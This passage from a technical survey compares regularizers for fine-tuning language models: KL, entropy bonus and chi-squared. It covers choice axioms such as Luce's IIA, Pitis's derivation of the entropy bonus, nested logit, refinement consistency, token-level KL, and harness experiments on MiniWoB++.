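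The optimal policy is also the KL policy raised to the power β/α and rescaled to sum to one. This resembles sampling at a higher temperature, a common way to get more varied text, but ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time. Slocum and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and asking for short stories about a doctor and a relative. The model trained with direct preference optimization kept producing the same name and family relationship. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 added variety but also produced strings that were not words, while their method increased variety with much less damage. Their method worked best with α between the KL setting and 1, and they suggest that noisy data may be why performance fell as α grew.

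*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) separates the two aims differently, using one loss term to align the model's preference estimates with the human data and another to keep the model near the reference. The regularizer therefore doesn't have to produce the match.

All of these methods need a reward whose choice probabilities match the shares people report. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, no such reward exists, because the Bradley–Terry model would require r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A.

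## What follows if irrelevant alternatives must not change relative odds?

Preference matching prescribes the whole policy for every reward, but a developer can ask for much less. Suppose a model gives answer A twice as often as answer B, and training then lowers the reward of a third answer, C. The probability that C loses moves to other answers, but the rewards of A and B have not changed, so the developer might want the model to keep choosing A twice as often as B. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the relative odds of any two responses stay the same when only the rewards of other responses change.

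### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce introduced the requirement in the 1950s and in 1977 still defended it as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state his choice axiom in terms of stages. For any set of responses A, and any smaller set B inside it that contains response i,

P(i from A) = P(B from A) × P(i from B).

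Here P(B from A) is the probability that a choice from A falls in B. Dividing the equation for one response in B by the equation for another cancels this factor, so the odds between the two are the same in A as in B. Luce proved that when every probability is positive, the axiom holds if and only if each response has a fixed weight and people choose in proportion to the weights.

If some probabilities can be zero, one more kind of rule satisfies the axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that such a rule keeps only the best responses according to some fixed ranking, then chooses among them in proportion to fixed weights. The KL policy approaches such a rule as β goes to zero, with the rewards as the ranking and the reference probabilities as the weights. Luce's axiom alone is therefore compatible with almost no regularization.

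The axiom also allows the weights to depend on the rewards in any way, since the choice model g(r_i)/Σ g(r_j) from the previous section satisfies it for every positive g. But adding the same constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy of a regularized objective. So if the odds between i and j depend only on r_i and r_j, they can depend only on the gap r_i − r_j.

### Three responses force an exponential

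Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, takes this form of the requirement as an axiom called Policy IIA. A single function ψ must give the odds for every pair:

π_i / π_j = ψ(r_i − r_j).

With three responses, the odds of 1 to 2 times the odds of 2 to 3 must equal the odds of 1 to 3. If the two gaps are x and y, this means

ψ(x) ψ(y) = ψ(x + y),

which is Cauchy's equation. A second axiom, policy monotonicity, requires a higher reward to bring a higher probability, so ψ is increasing and must be exp(bd) for a gap of d, with b > 0. The policy is therefore the softmax of the rewards multiplied by b, which is the inverse temperature. It corresponds to 1/β in an entropy-regularized objective.

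With only two responses, the argument fails because consistency requires only that ψ(d)ψ(−d) = 1. For example, the probability of choosing the better response could follow the normal curve instead of the logistic one. A reward gap of 1 would then give a probability of 84.1%, or odds of 5.3, and a gap of 2 would give odds of 43. With three responses whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, no policy can reproduce these odds for every pair, because the two gaps of 1 imply odds of 5.3 squared, or about 28, between the best and worst responses.

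Preference data usually consist of choices between two responses, so IIA does not imply the Bradley–Terry model unless raters also choose from larger sets. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly treats the function that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities as unknown, rather than assuming it is logistic.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, found the same exception in a model of noisy judgment, where each option has a fixed value plus independent random noise from a common distribution, and people choose the option with the highest total. Noise from the Gumbel (double exponential) distribution produces Luce's choice probabilities. Some other distributions produce them for pairs, but Yellott proved that only the Gumbel distribution produces them for both pairs and triples.

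A weaker condition is enough to select Gumbel noise. Suppose someone chooses among coffee, tea and milk, and a host then offers k identical cups of each. The condition is that the probability of choosing coffee should not change. In the model, the best of k cups has the distribution of the largest of k noise terms. If the noise is Gumbel, this is the original distribution shifted up by log k, so all three drinks gain equally. Yellott showed that no other distribution meets the condition.

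### From the policy to the regularizer

If we know the policy at every reward, we can determine its regularizer up to a constant, by the conjugacy argument in the previous section. So when there are three or more responses, the only regularizer consistent with Policy IIA and monotonicity is the entropy bonus, with β = 1/b.

Economists usually observe choices without knowing the rewards behind them, so they need a different argument. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, consider a person who picks probabilities p_i to maximize

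Σ [u_i p_i − c(p_i)],

where u_i is the unknown utility of option i, and c is a strictly convex cost function that is the same for every option and every menu. They call this additive perturbed utility. The slope of c falls to minus infinity at zero, which keeps every probability positive. The first-order condition is u_i + λ = c′(p_i), with a separate λ for each menu. In every menu that contains i and j, therefore,

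c′(p_i) − c′(p_j) = u_i − u_j.

Under IIA, adding options to a menu multiplies p_i and p_j by the same factor k and leaves the utilities unchanged. This gives c′(kp) − c′(kq) = c′(p) − c′(q) for any two probabilities p and q that occur in one menu. The change c′(kp) − c′(p) is then the same for p and q, so it depends only on k. If p and q are too large to occur together, a third, smaller probability connects them. Shrinking by k and then by l must produce the sum of the two changes, which is Cauchy's equation in logarithmic form. Since c′ is increasing, it must be β log p plus a constant, and integrating gives

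c(p) = βp log p + γp + δ.

The last two terms do not affect the choice from any menu. The derivation needs a collection of menus rich enough to contain all these combinations of probabilities, which Fudenberg and colleagues assume in their uniqueness theorem.

Every additive cost function satisfies a rescaled version of IIA, since the ratio of exp(c′(p_i)) to exp(c′(p_j)) is the same in every menu. Entropy is the case where the probabilities need no rescaling. The table shows the actual odds of a response with a reward of 1 against any one of n others with a reward of 0.

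| Cost c(p) | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p log p | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| −log p | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| p² | 3 | 4 | 12 |

With the logarithmic cost, the odds approach 1 as the menu grows. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that such costs could describe people who take less care over options they rarely choose. With the quadratic cost, the odds move away from 1, because adding options subtracts the same amount from each existing probability, which reduces the smaller ones by a larger proportion.

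The quadratic cost corresponds to Tsallis entropy with q = 2. Pitis tested a range of Tsallis entropies by fixing the rewards of two responses at 1 and 0. The other rewards were drawn at random between −3 and 3, 500 times. The log odds of the fixed pair stayed constant only at q = 1, which is Shannon entropy. For q above 1, the log odds grew without limit as either response's probability approached zero.

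### Pitis's theorem

Both arguments assume that the policy maximizes a regularized objective. Pitis instead derives the entropy bonus from axioms about the value of having a choice. In standard expected utility theory, a lottery is worth the weighted average of its outcomes, so no random choice can be worth more than its best outcome. An entropy bonus breaks this rule. With rewards (0, 1, 1) and β = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.845 and an entropy of 1.017, for a total of 1.862, which exceeds the best reward of 1.

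Pitis resolves the conflict by distinguishing lotteries that the environment imposes from choices that the agent makes. Expected utility theory applies to the lotteries, but an agent that makes its own choice can also benefit from being able to adapt. The entropy bonus measures the value of this ability.

Let V(B) be the value of being free to choose from a set B, with V equal to r_i when response i is the only one available. Two axioms concern the policy and two concern V:

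- Policy IIA: the odds of two responses depend only on the gap between their rewards.
- Policy monotonicity: a response with a higher reward has a higher probability.
- Value IIA: the probability of choosing i from B depends only on how much V falls when i is removed from B, through one function for all sets.
- Value monotonicity: raising rewards never lowers V.

As shown above, the first two properties give the softmax. If value IIA and value monotonicity also hold, the value lost when a response is removed from a set depends only on that response's probability p, so we can write the loss as f(p). This f is unrelated to the generator of an f-divergence.

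We can remove either response from a set of two, so V = r₁ + f(π₂) = r₂ + f(π₁). Using the softmax to replace r₁ − r₂ gives the two-response equation:

f(p) − f(1 − p) = (1/b) log(p/(1 − p)).

With three responses, we can start from response 1 and add 2 and then 3, or 3 and then 2. When only responses 1 and 2 are present, Policy IIA makes the probability of response 2 equal to π₂/(1 − π₃). Both orders must lead to the same final value, so

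f(π₂/(1 − π₃)) + f(π₃) = f(π₃/(1 − π₂)) + f(π₂).

The function −(1/b) log(1 − p) solves both equations. To show that it is the only solution, let h be the difference between any solution f and this function. The first equation becomes h(p) = h(1 − p), and h also satisfies the second equation. Because f never decreases, h can only jump upward, but its symmetry would turn an upward jump at p into a downward one at 1 − p. So h is continuous. It is also zero at both ends, because removing a response with zero probability has no effect.

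Suppose h had a positive maximum M at some probability p₀. Setting π₃ = p₀ and π₂ = p₀(1 − p₀) makes both terms on the left equal to M. Neither term on the right can exceed M, so both equal M, and h also equals M at the smaller probability p₀(1 − p₀). Repeating this step gives a sequence of probabilities that shrinks to zero while h stays at M, which contradicts h(0) = 0. The same argument rules out a negative minimum, so h is zero everywhere.

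Finally, build the full set one response at a time. Write s_k for π₁ + ⋯ + π_k. Adding response k contributes f(π_k/s_k) = (1/b)(log s_k − log s_{k−1}), and when we add these terms, everything cancels except the two ends:

V = r₁ − (1/b) log π₁ = (1/b) log Σ exp(b r_j).

This is log-sum-exp, which equals the expected reward plus H(π)/b. In the example with rewards (0, 1, 1), removing response 3 lowers V from 1.862 to 1.313, a loss of 0.549. The probability of response 3 is therefore 1 − exp(−0.549), or 0.422, as in the earlier table of policies.

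In multi-step problems, further axioms connect the value of each decision to the values of later ones. The result is the soft Bellman equation, in which log-sum-exp replaces the usual maximum over actions.

### Why Value IIA carries most of the weight

Value IIA is new in this work, and Pitis acknowledges that much of the proof depends on it. Policy IIA already implies that removing any response of probability p multiplies the other probabilities by 1/(1 − p). Value IIA adds that removing any response of probability p reduces the value by the same amount. The expected reward alone does not satisfy this. If n responses are equally good, removing one leaves the expected reward unchanged for every n, even though the probability of the removed response, 1/n, varies with n.

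A KL penalty can also violate Value IIA. With a uniform reference over n responses, the optimal policy is the same softmax as with an entropy bonus, but the highest possible score is (1/b) log of the average of exp(b r_j) instead of the sum. Pitis notes that this value function, called mellowmax, violates the axiom. For example, at b = 1, adding a response of reward 0 to a single response of reward 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.620, because the policy is now penalized for departing from a reference that spreads over both.

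The score falls only because the reference changes with the set. If we keep the original reference and restrict the policy to fewer responses, removing one of probability p lowers the score by −β log(1 − p), as in Pitis's solution. But the value of a single response is then r_i + β log ref_i instead of r_i.

Pitis gives two alternatives to the value axioms. One assumes the additive form of Fudenberg and colleagues. The other is marginal consistency, which requires the derivative of V with respect to r_i to equal π_i. Integrating the softmax probability of response i as r_i rises from minus infinity to its actual value then gives −(1/b) log(1 − π_i), the same loss as before.

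Any regularized objective with a unique optimum satisfies marginal consistency, as the previous section showed. A developer who fine-tunes a model by maximizing such an objective therefore needs only the policy axioms to get the entropy result. Value IIA matters to someone who accepts the softmax but hasn't decided how an agent should value its future choices. Pitis concedes that the axioms don't give that person a reason to value choice in the first place.

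### Adding a reference policy

Policy IIA makes responses with equal rewards equally likely, which excludes a KL penalty unless the reference is uniform. To allow for a reference, give each pair its own function, so that π_i/π_j = ψ_ij(r_i − r_j). With three responses, consistency now requires

ψ_12(x) ψ_23(y) = ψ_13(x + y),

and the same for every other ordering. Setting x or y to zero shows that all these functions are the same apart from constant factors. Dividing each by its value at zero leaves a single function that satisfies Cauchy's equation, and the constant factors must be ratios of fixed weights, one for each response. The policy is therefore proportional to w_i exp(b r_i).

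IIA does not determine the weights. If the policy must equal the reference when all rewards are equal, then w_i = ref_i, and

log(π_i/π_j) = (r_i − r_j)/β + log(ref_i/ref_j).

Pitis calls this generalized IIA. By conjugacy, the only regularizer that produces it is KL.

The three-response example shows how KL differs from chi-squared, another f-divergence. The reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rewards are (0, 1, 1), and β = 1. If the reward of response 3 drops to 0, the odds of response 2 to response 1 stay at 1.63 under KL. Under chi-squared, the policy changes from (0.25, 0.45, 0.30) to (0.35, 0.51, 0.14), so these odds fall from 1.8 to 1.46.

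No version of these axioms fixes β, because the policy depends only on r/β. Pitis concludes that tuning the reward scale and the penalty coefficient separately is redundant.

A similar formula appears in the theory of rational inattention, which describes people who choose how much to learn about their situation before they act, with a penalty for learning more. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, recall that when the penalty is Shannon's mutual information, the probability of an action in a given situation is proportional to its average probability across situations times the exponential of its payoff. The person's average behavior takes the place of the reference policy. That average can change when a new action becomes available, so the odds in a given situation can change too. With other penalties, a different function replaces the exponential.

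### When should the odds change?

Some sensible rules violate IIA. Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning which option is best, draws a plausible value for every option and picks the highest. In an example from Pitis, option a is worth 2 or 5 and option b is worth 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. Option a wins in three of them, so its odds against b are 3 to 1. If a third option worth exactly 3 is added, it wins the case in which a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, and the odds fall to 2 to 1. The third option takes a win from a only when a's value is low, and it is hard to see why a good rule should ignore this.

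The best-known objection to IIA, which the economist Gérard Debreu raised in a 1960 review of Luce's book, is that a new option closely resembling an existing one should take probability mostly from that one. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with a model that guesses a person's favorite pet. If people are evenly divided between dogs and cats, "dog" and "cat" should each have a probability of ½. Adding the guess "feline" should not affect dog lovers, so "dog" should stay at ½ while "cat" and "feline" get ¼ each. But IIA keeps the odds between "dog" and "cat" even, so if all three words have equal rewards, each gets ⅓.

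In RLHF, this requirement can make training favor the wrong responses. Xu and colleagues suppose that 60% of people want one kind of message and 40% want another, and that people choose at random between messages of the kind they want. If a query offers two messages of the more popular kind and one of the other, they are chosen 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. A Plackett–Luce reward model fitted to these shares gives the message of the less popular kind the highest reward, log(4/3) above each of the other two.

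The fitted reward favors the popular kind only if people choose it more often than its average share of the messages in queries that contain both kinds. With pairs that share is always one half, so the reward favors whichever kind the majority chooses. When a model that writes the popular kind 80% of the time generates all the messages, the average share is 60% for three-message queries and about 66% for four-message queries. If people choose the popular kind 60% of the time, the reward therefore favors the other kind when queries have four messages. Xu and colleagues prove that when people choose the popular kind less often than its average share, both standard RLHF and DPO almost always produce the less popular kind once there are enough data. The reward term in their formula grows with the amount of data, so the KL penalty eventually becomes too weak to prevent this.

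They also tested the effect with a real reward model, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose the GPT-4 answers about 70% of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model gave higher scores to GPT-4's answers, and its ranking matched the annotators' choice in about 70% of test cases. When trained on queries with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, it gave higher scores to GPT-3.5's. This is expected from the averages, since GPT-4 wrote 75% of the answers but its answers were chosen only 70% of the time. The experiment shows that the failure can happen in practice, but because it used a single question, it provides little evidence of how often.

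Other training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, much like preference matching, adjusts the policy so that its relative probabilities match people's choices. If the popular category contains 10 equivalent messages and the other contains 100, and people prefer each popular message 60:40 over each message in the other category, matching those preferences gives the popular category only 13% of the probability (15/115). Xu and colleagues expect this to favor ideas that take longer to express, because there are more ways to word them.

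These failures have different implications for the choice of regularizer. In reward learning, the error comes from assuming that people's choices satisfy IIA. Developers can avoid it by using pairwise comparisons or a better choice model, and still use KL in the final step. In inclusive learning, the policy itself treats every wording as a separate option. An entropy bonus does the same, and Pitis gives an example in which paraphrases of one answer crowd out a distinct one.

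Rewards fitted to pairwise comparisons can still depend on irrelevant alternatives. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), most people prefer response B to response R, but adding a response G to the comparisons makes a Bradley–Terry model give R the highest reward. This violates the social choice version of IIA, which concerns how to combine many people's rankings. Luce's condition concerns the policy after the rewards are fixed, so a KL-regularized policy can satisfy it while using rewards that violate the social choice condition.

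### Grouping similar responses

The usual remedy for Debreu's objection is nested logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. It sorts similar options into groups called nests and applies IIA only within each nest. Pitis suggests it for language models and gives the choice rule, from which we can work out the regularizer. Let P_k be the total probability of nest k, and H_k the entropy of the choice within it. The rule maximizes

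Σ π_i r_i + β_out H(P) + β_in Σ P_k H_k,

where β_out controls the spread across nests and β_in the spread within them. If the two coefficients are equal, the chain rule for entropy combines the last two terms into a single entropy bonus. Nested logit therefore keeps the two stages of the chain rule but prices them differently. We can add a reference policy by replacing each entropy with minus the corresponding KL divergence.

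Suppose "cat" and "feline" share a nest and all three words, including "dog", have equal rewards. The odds of that nest to "dog" are then 2 to the power β_in/β_out. If the two coefficients are equal, "dog" gets a third of the probability. Halving β_in with β_out fixed raises this to 41%, and it approaches one half as β_in approaches zero, which is consistent with Debreu's objection.

Bloedel and colleagues use the same idea to measure the cost of information. Their nested Shannon entropy describes someone who first learns which group of similar situations they are in and then distinguishes between situations within that group. They show that the resulting behavior is related to nested logit.

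The axioms here don't determine which responses belong together, so someone still has to decide. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that exact duplicates are unlikely among generated texts, and that realistic copies differ by a synonym or a slight change in grammar. A chain of such small changes can lead from one answer to a very different one, with no obvious boundary between nests. As of July 2026, Pitis knew of no RLHF method that used nested logit.

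Another option is to replace IIA with a requirement that places no condition on similar responses. In *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) consider two unrelated decisions whose payoffs are added together. They require the choice probabilities for each decision to be the same whether a person faces it alone or together with the other. The rules that satisfy this requirement, along with monotonicity and continuity, are exactly the mixtures of softmax rules. When the reward is a single number, such a mixture draws b from a fixed distribution and then applies the softmax with that b.

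Such a mixture can violate IIA. If b is 1 or 3 with equal probability, a response with reward 1 has odds of 5.3 to 1 over a response with reward 0, and adding another response with reward 1 lowers these odds to 5.1 to 1. The mixture has a convex regularizer as long as b stays above some positive number. The response probabilities are the derivatives, with respect to the rewards, of the average of (1/b) log Σ exp(b r_j) over the distribution of b, and the regularizer is the convex conjugate of this average. Independence across separate decisions therefore allows a family of regularizers, and the entropy bonus is the case in which b is constant.

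With a single reward, these mixtures don't solve Debreu's problem, because monotonicity makes equally good responses equally likely, so "dog" still gets probability ⅓. The theorem of Sandomirskiy and colleagues also covers outcomes with several dimensions, such as appeal to dog lovers and appeal to cat lovers. If half the draws put a large weight on the first dimension and half on the second, the mixture comes close to ½ for "dog" and ¼ each for "cat" and "feline".

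## Which regularizers are unaffected by splitting responses into finer ones?

Debreu's objection depends on how the options are counted. "Cat" and "feline" are two responses on a list of words but one on a list of animals, and a developer might not want the policy to depend on which list is used. Refinement consistency, the requirement that a finer description leave the policy unchanged, has two forms. The weak form requires that splitting a response into variants with the same reward leave its total probability unchanged. The strong form requires that choosing in stages produce the same policy as choosing among all the responses at once. Choosing in stages means sorting the responses into groups, valuing each group at the highest regularized score attainable within it, choosing a group, and then choosing a response from that group.

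### Ten paraphrases of one answer

An entropy bonus fails the weak requirement. If two answers have equal rewards, each gets half the probability. In an example from Pitis, a model can phrase one of them in ten ways. The optimal policy then gives each of the eleven strings the same probability, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the other answer gets 9%. In general, splitting a response into m equally good variants has the same effect as raising its reward by β log m, which is 0.23 for ten paraphrases at β = 0.1. With a smaller β, a smaller difference in reward is enough to outweigh this effect, but when the rewards are equal, the split is the same for any positive β.

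Every f-divergence with a strictly convex generator passes, provided that the variants share the original response's reference probability. Suppose a response with reference probability s splits into variants with reference probabilities s_1, …, s_m, which add up to s. A policy that gives the variants probabilities p_1, …, p_m, with total p, pays

Σ s_j f(p_j/s_j) ≥ s f(p/s).

The inequality holds because the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the ratios p_j/s_j, weighted by s_j/s, average to p/s. The right side is the penalty on the original response, and by strict convexity the two sides are equal only when all the ratios are the same. The penalty is therefore smallest when p is spread over the variants in proportion to the reference, and it then equals the penalty before the split. The expected reward depends only on p, so splitting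 doesn't change the optimal p either.

The same conclusion holds for any penalty that satisfies data processing, including Rényi divergences, because data processing implies sufficiency, which means that the penalty doesn't change when a response's probability is split in the same proportions as under the reference.

Half the squared Euclidean distance violates data processing, and it is also affected by splitting. Take two responses with reference probabilities of one half, rewards of 0 and 0.4, and β = 1. The better response gets probability 0.70. If it is split into ten variants, each with reference probability 0.05 and reward 0.4, they get 0.864 in total, because ten small changes have a smaller sum of squares than one large change with the same total.

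The condition on the reference matters in practice. If the reference gives the ten paraphrases 5% each and the other answer 50%, a KL penalty keeps the two answers even. If the reference gives all eleven strings the same probability, the penalty keeps the 91:9 split. When a regularizer passes the weak requirement, the developer's list of responses has no effect of its own, but the regularizer doesn't correct a reference model that already favors answers with many wordings.

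### Choosing in stages

Variants of an answer rarely have exactly the same reward, so the strong requirement also has to assign a value to a group with unequal rewards. Take the reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with rewards (0, 1, 0.5) and β = 1, and group the last two responses. Within the group, the reference probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Under KL, the group's highest regularized score is

log(0.6 exp(1) + 0.4 exp(0.5)) ≈ 0.829.

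The group's value of 0.829 is slightly more than its average reward of 0.8, because the policy can give the better response more probability. The first stage is a choice between rewards of 0 and 0.829, with reference probabilities of one half each, so response 1 has probability 1/(1 + exp(0.829)) = 0.304. Choosing among all three responses at once gives it the same probability. Using the group's average reward in the first stage would give 0.310 instead.

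For chi-squared, with generator (t − 1)²/2, optimizing over all three responses at once multiplies each reference probability by 1 + r_i − 0.4, where 0.4 is the reference policy's mean reward. This gives the policy (0.30, 0.48, 0.22). Optimizing in stages, with responses 2 and 3 grouped, gives probabilities of (0.72, 0.28) within the group. The group's value is 0.83, its expected reward of 0.86 minus a penalty of 0.03. The first stage then gives response 1 a probability of 0.5 × (1 − 0.415) = 0.2925 rather than 0.30. Grouping the first two responses instead gives a third answer.

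| Regularizer | Response 1, chosen at once | Last two grouped | First two grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Chi-squared | 0.300 | 0.2925 | 0.312 |

The chain rules for KL and chi-squared explain the difference. Let P be the probability of choosing a group, and S its reference probability. KL weights the penalty within the group by P, which is also the weight on the group's expected reward, so the best choice within the group doesn't depend on P. Chi-squared weights that penalty by P²/S, so the effective coefficient within the group is β P/S, which does depend on P. In the example, optimizing over all responses at once raises the group's probability from 0.5 to 0.7, so the effective coefficient is 1.4. Optimizing the group separately uses β = 1 and gives response 2 a larger share of the group's probability.

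The entropy bonus passes the strong requirement but fails the weak one. With β = 1, a group of ten equally good paraphrases has a regularized value of r + log 10, and the first stage includes the extra log 10. If a penalty is never negative and is zero at the reference, a group of equally good responses has a regularized value of exactly r, so any such penalty that passes the strong requirement also passes the weak one.

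### Do these requirements force KL?

The entropy bonus also meets the strong requirement, so that requirement alone does not single out KL, though it comes close. Suppose a regularizer is defined for every finite set of responses and every reference without zeros. Suppose also that there is always a single optimal policy, which gives every response positive probability and depends on the rewards.

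In stages, the choice within a group uses only that group's rewards and reference probabilities. If the strong requirement holds, nothing outside the group can affect the odds between its members. Any two responses can form a group, and adding a constant to every reward never changes an optimal policy, so the odds of each pair depend only on the gap between its rewards. This is the version of IIA from the previous section that gives each pair its own function. For three or more responses, it led through Cauchy's equation to

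π_i ∝ w_i exp(b r_i).

That derivation assumed that raising a response's reward raises its probability. Optimality already guarantees as much of this as the derivation needs, because raising one response's reward can never lower its optimal probability. b cannot depend on the reference, since any two pairs of responses can belong to the same larger set.

This condition still leaves the weights w_i free. Equal weights give the entropy bonus, while weights equal to a power of the reference probabilities give Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues' method that puts separate coefficients on the two parts of the KL penalty. Both satisfy this condition. The chain rule also left the weights free, until the vanishing condition fixed them.

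The weak requirement can also show that the weights are the reference probabilities. Suppose three responses have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and split them into five, three and two variants, each with reference probability 0.1. If all the rewards are equal and the numbering of responses doesn't matter, the optimal policy gives each variant 0.1. By the weak requirement, the original responses must then get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are their reference probabilities. The same argument works for any rational reference probabilities, and continuity extends it to the others. On this argument, by conjugacy, the two requirements together leave KL as the only regularizer, with an undetermined coefficient, given the assumptions about unique and positive optimal policies.

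Mathematical finance has a related theorem about values instead of policies. A risk measure assigns one number to an uncertain loss, and the highest regularized score behaves like one if we read rewards as losses. Raising rewards never lowers it, adding a constant to every reward adds that constant to the score, and zero rewards give a score of zero when the penalty vanishes at the reference. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, consider measures with three further properties:

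- The value depends only on the probability distribution of the outcome.
- Evaluating in stages gives the same value as evaluating at once.
- Adding a positive amount on any event of positive probability makes the value of an otherwise zero outcome positive.

They prove that such a measure must have the form (1/γ) log E[exp(γX)], or be one of its limits as γ approaches zero or infinity. If X is the reward under the reference policy and γ = 1/β, this is the optimal score under a KL penalty. The limit at zero corresponds to never leaving the reference, and the limit at infinity to having no penalty. The theorem also allows negative γ, but the optimal score of a regularized objective is convex in the rewards, which rules out negative values.

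Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer first proved the result for infinitely many stages, and the new proof needs only two. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that the penalty corresponding to this formula is the KL divergence conditional on what is known at each stage. The theorem assumes fresh, continuous randomness at every stage, so it doesn't directly cover a finite list of responses. The argument about policies does cover finite lists, but assumes that the requirement holds for every grouping.

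### Tokens and whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, so the responses that share a beginning form a natural group. A developer can penalize departures from the reference for each token or for the response as a whole. With KL, the chain rule makes the two equal:

KL(whole response) = expected sum of KL(next token, given the text so far).

The expectation is over text that the current policy writes, not text from the reference. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use this identity to move between a formulation of RLHF that treats each completion as a single action and one that treats each token as an action. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, note that the probabilities must include the decision to stop. For example, if the reference ends a response after the first sentence half the time and the policy does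 so 90% of the time, that decision alone contributes 0.368 to the KL divergence.

For other divergences, the two formulations give different policies. Suppose we penalize the chi-squared divergence of each token, averaged over the text the policy writes. If the first token separates response 1 from the other two in the example, response 1 gets probability 0.2925, as in the table. If the first token separates response 3 from the other two, response 1 gets 0.312. Penalizing whole responses gives it 0.300. A per-token chi-squared penalty therefore meets the strong requirement for groups that share a beginning, but the policy depends on how the tokenizer divides the text.

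Beiglböck and colleagues find the same freedom in finance. They argue that the first of the three properties is very demanding, because it prevents the value from depending on when the uncertainty is resolved. Under a mild continuity condition, if the value may also depend on how information arrives over time, each stage can use its own risk measure, and the logarithmic formula is no longer the only option.

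Discounting breaks the identity for KL too. Reinforcement learning often multiplies the terms at step t by γ^t, where γ is now a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) applies this factor to both the reward and the KL penalty at each step, for simulated robots and other control tasks. The discounted sum is then the KL divergence between sequences that an outside process may cut off after any step, with probability 1 − γ, rather than between complete sequences. Later choices count for less because fewer sequences reach them.

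For a language model, this makes the policy depend on the number of tokens. Suppose the first token determines which of two responses the model writes. Both have a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one half, but one is a single token long and the other is 100 tokens long. With γ = 0.99, the longer response's reward is discounted to 0.99^99, or about 0.37, at the first token. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then favors the short response by about 550 to 1. Without discounting, the two would be equally likely. A tokenizer that encoded the longer response in fewer tokens would also change the odds. Brown and colleagues state their algorithm for any γ but use only γ = 1 for language models.

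### Different outputs that carry out the same action

Refinement consistency is more concrete for agents that use tools. The software that executes what a model writes, called a harness, may treat a JSON object and a function call as the same database query. Counting the two strings separately then gives a different distribution from counting them as one action. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) point out that when several actions have the same effect, varied actions need not produce varied outcomes. They propose maximizing the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action.

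With a KL penalty, redundant outputs do no harm at the optimum. Mu, Shen and Shu group outputs by the action they carry out and apply the chain rule for KL divergence. If the outputs in a group have the same reward and consequences, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy. The problem then reduces to a KL-regularized choice among actions, where each action's reference probability is the sum of the reference probabilities of its outputs.

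Their experiments show how far a trained network can be from this ideal. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, on three kinds of task from MiniWoB++, a collection of simple web pages. The model had to tick checkboxes with given labels, tick boxes whose labels were synonyms of the given words, or click numbers in ascending order. It received each page as a JSON object and chose from a menu that labeled each action with a letter. The researchers then froze the weights and changed only how the tasks were presented, using 576 tasks the model had not trained on.

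| Presentation | States where the most probable action changed | Task success | Shortfall from the best regularized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 85.0% | 0.015 |
| Observation fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% | 0.484 |
| Menu as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% | 0.023 |
| Letters shifted by one | 27.7% | 57.1% | 0.148 |
| Letters in reverse order | 30.0% | 68.2% | 0.130 |
| Letters permuted | 25.3% | 67.6% | 0.110 |

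None of these changes affected the optimal policy. The researchers kept the rewards, the effects of each action and the reference probabilities of the actions fixed, and checked by solving for the optimum under every presentation. The best attainable return was about 0.438 throughout. The shortfall in the last column is β times the KL divergence from the optimal policy, summed over the model's discounted decisions. This extends the identity used in the first section to prove the KL policy optimal.

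The three rows with new letters are the closest to refinement consistency, because they rename the outputs and update the menu to match. Reversing the fields changes the input, which no requirement on the regularizer addresses. In both cases the failure comes from the network, which had never trained on the new format. The experiment gives no evidence that another regularizer would have done better, because all the presentations used the same KL objective.

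The experiment also deliberately held the reference fixed. In ordinary use, the reference model would receive the new format too, which could change its action probabilities and the optimum. In the same study, a harness that only added instructions to the prompt raised the best attainable return in some comparisons, because the instructions changed the reference model's behavior.

Another harness let the model make two clicks in one decision. The discount factor was 0.95 per decision, so finishing a task with such a pair raised the discounted reward by about 5% compared with making the same two clicks separately.

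### Duplicates in the preference data

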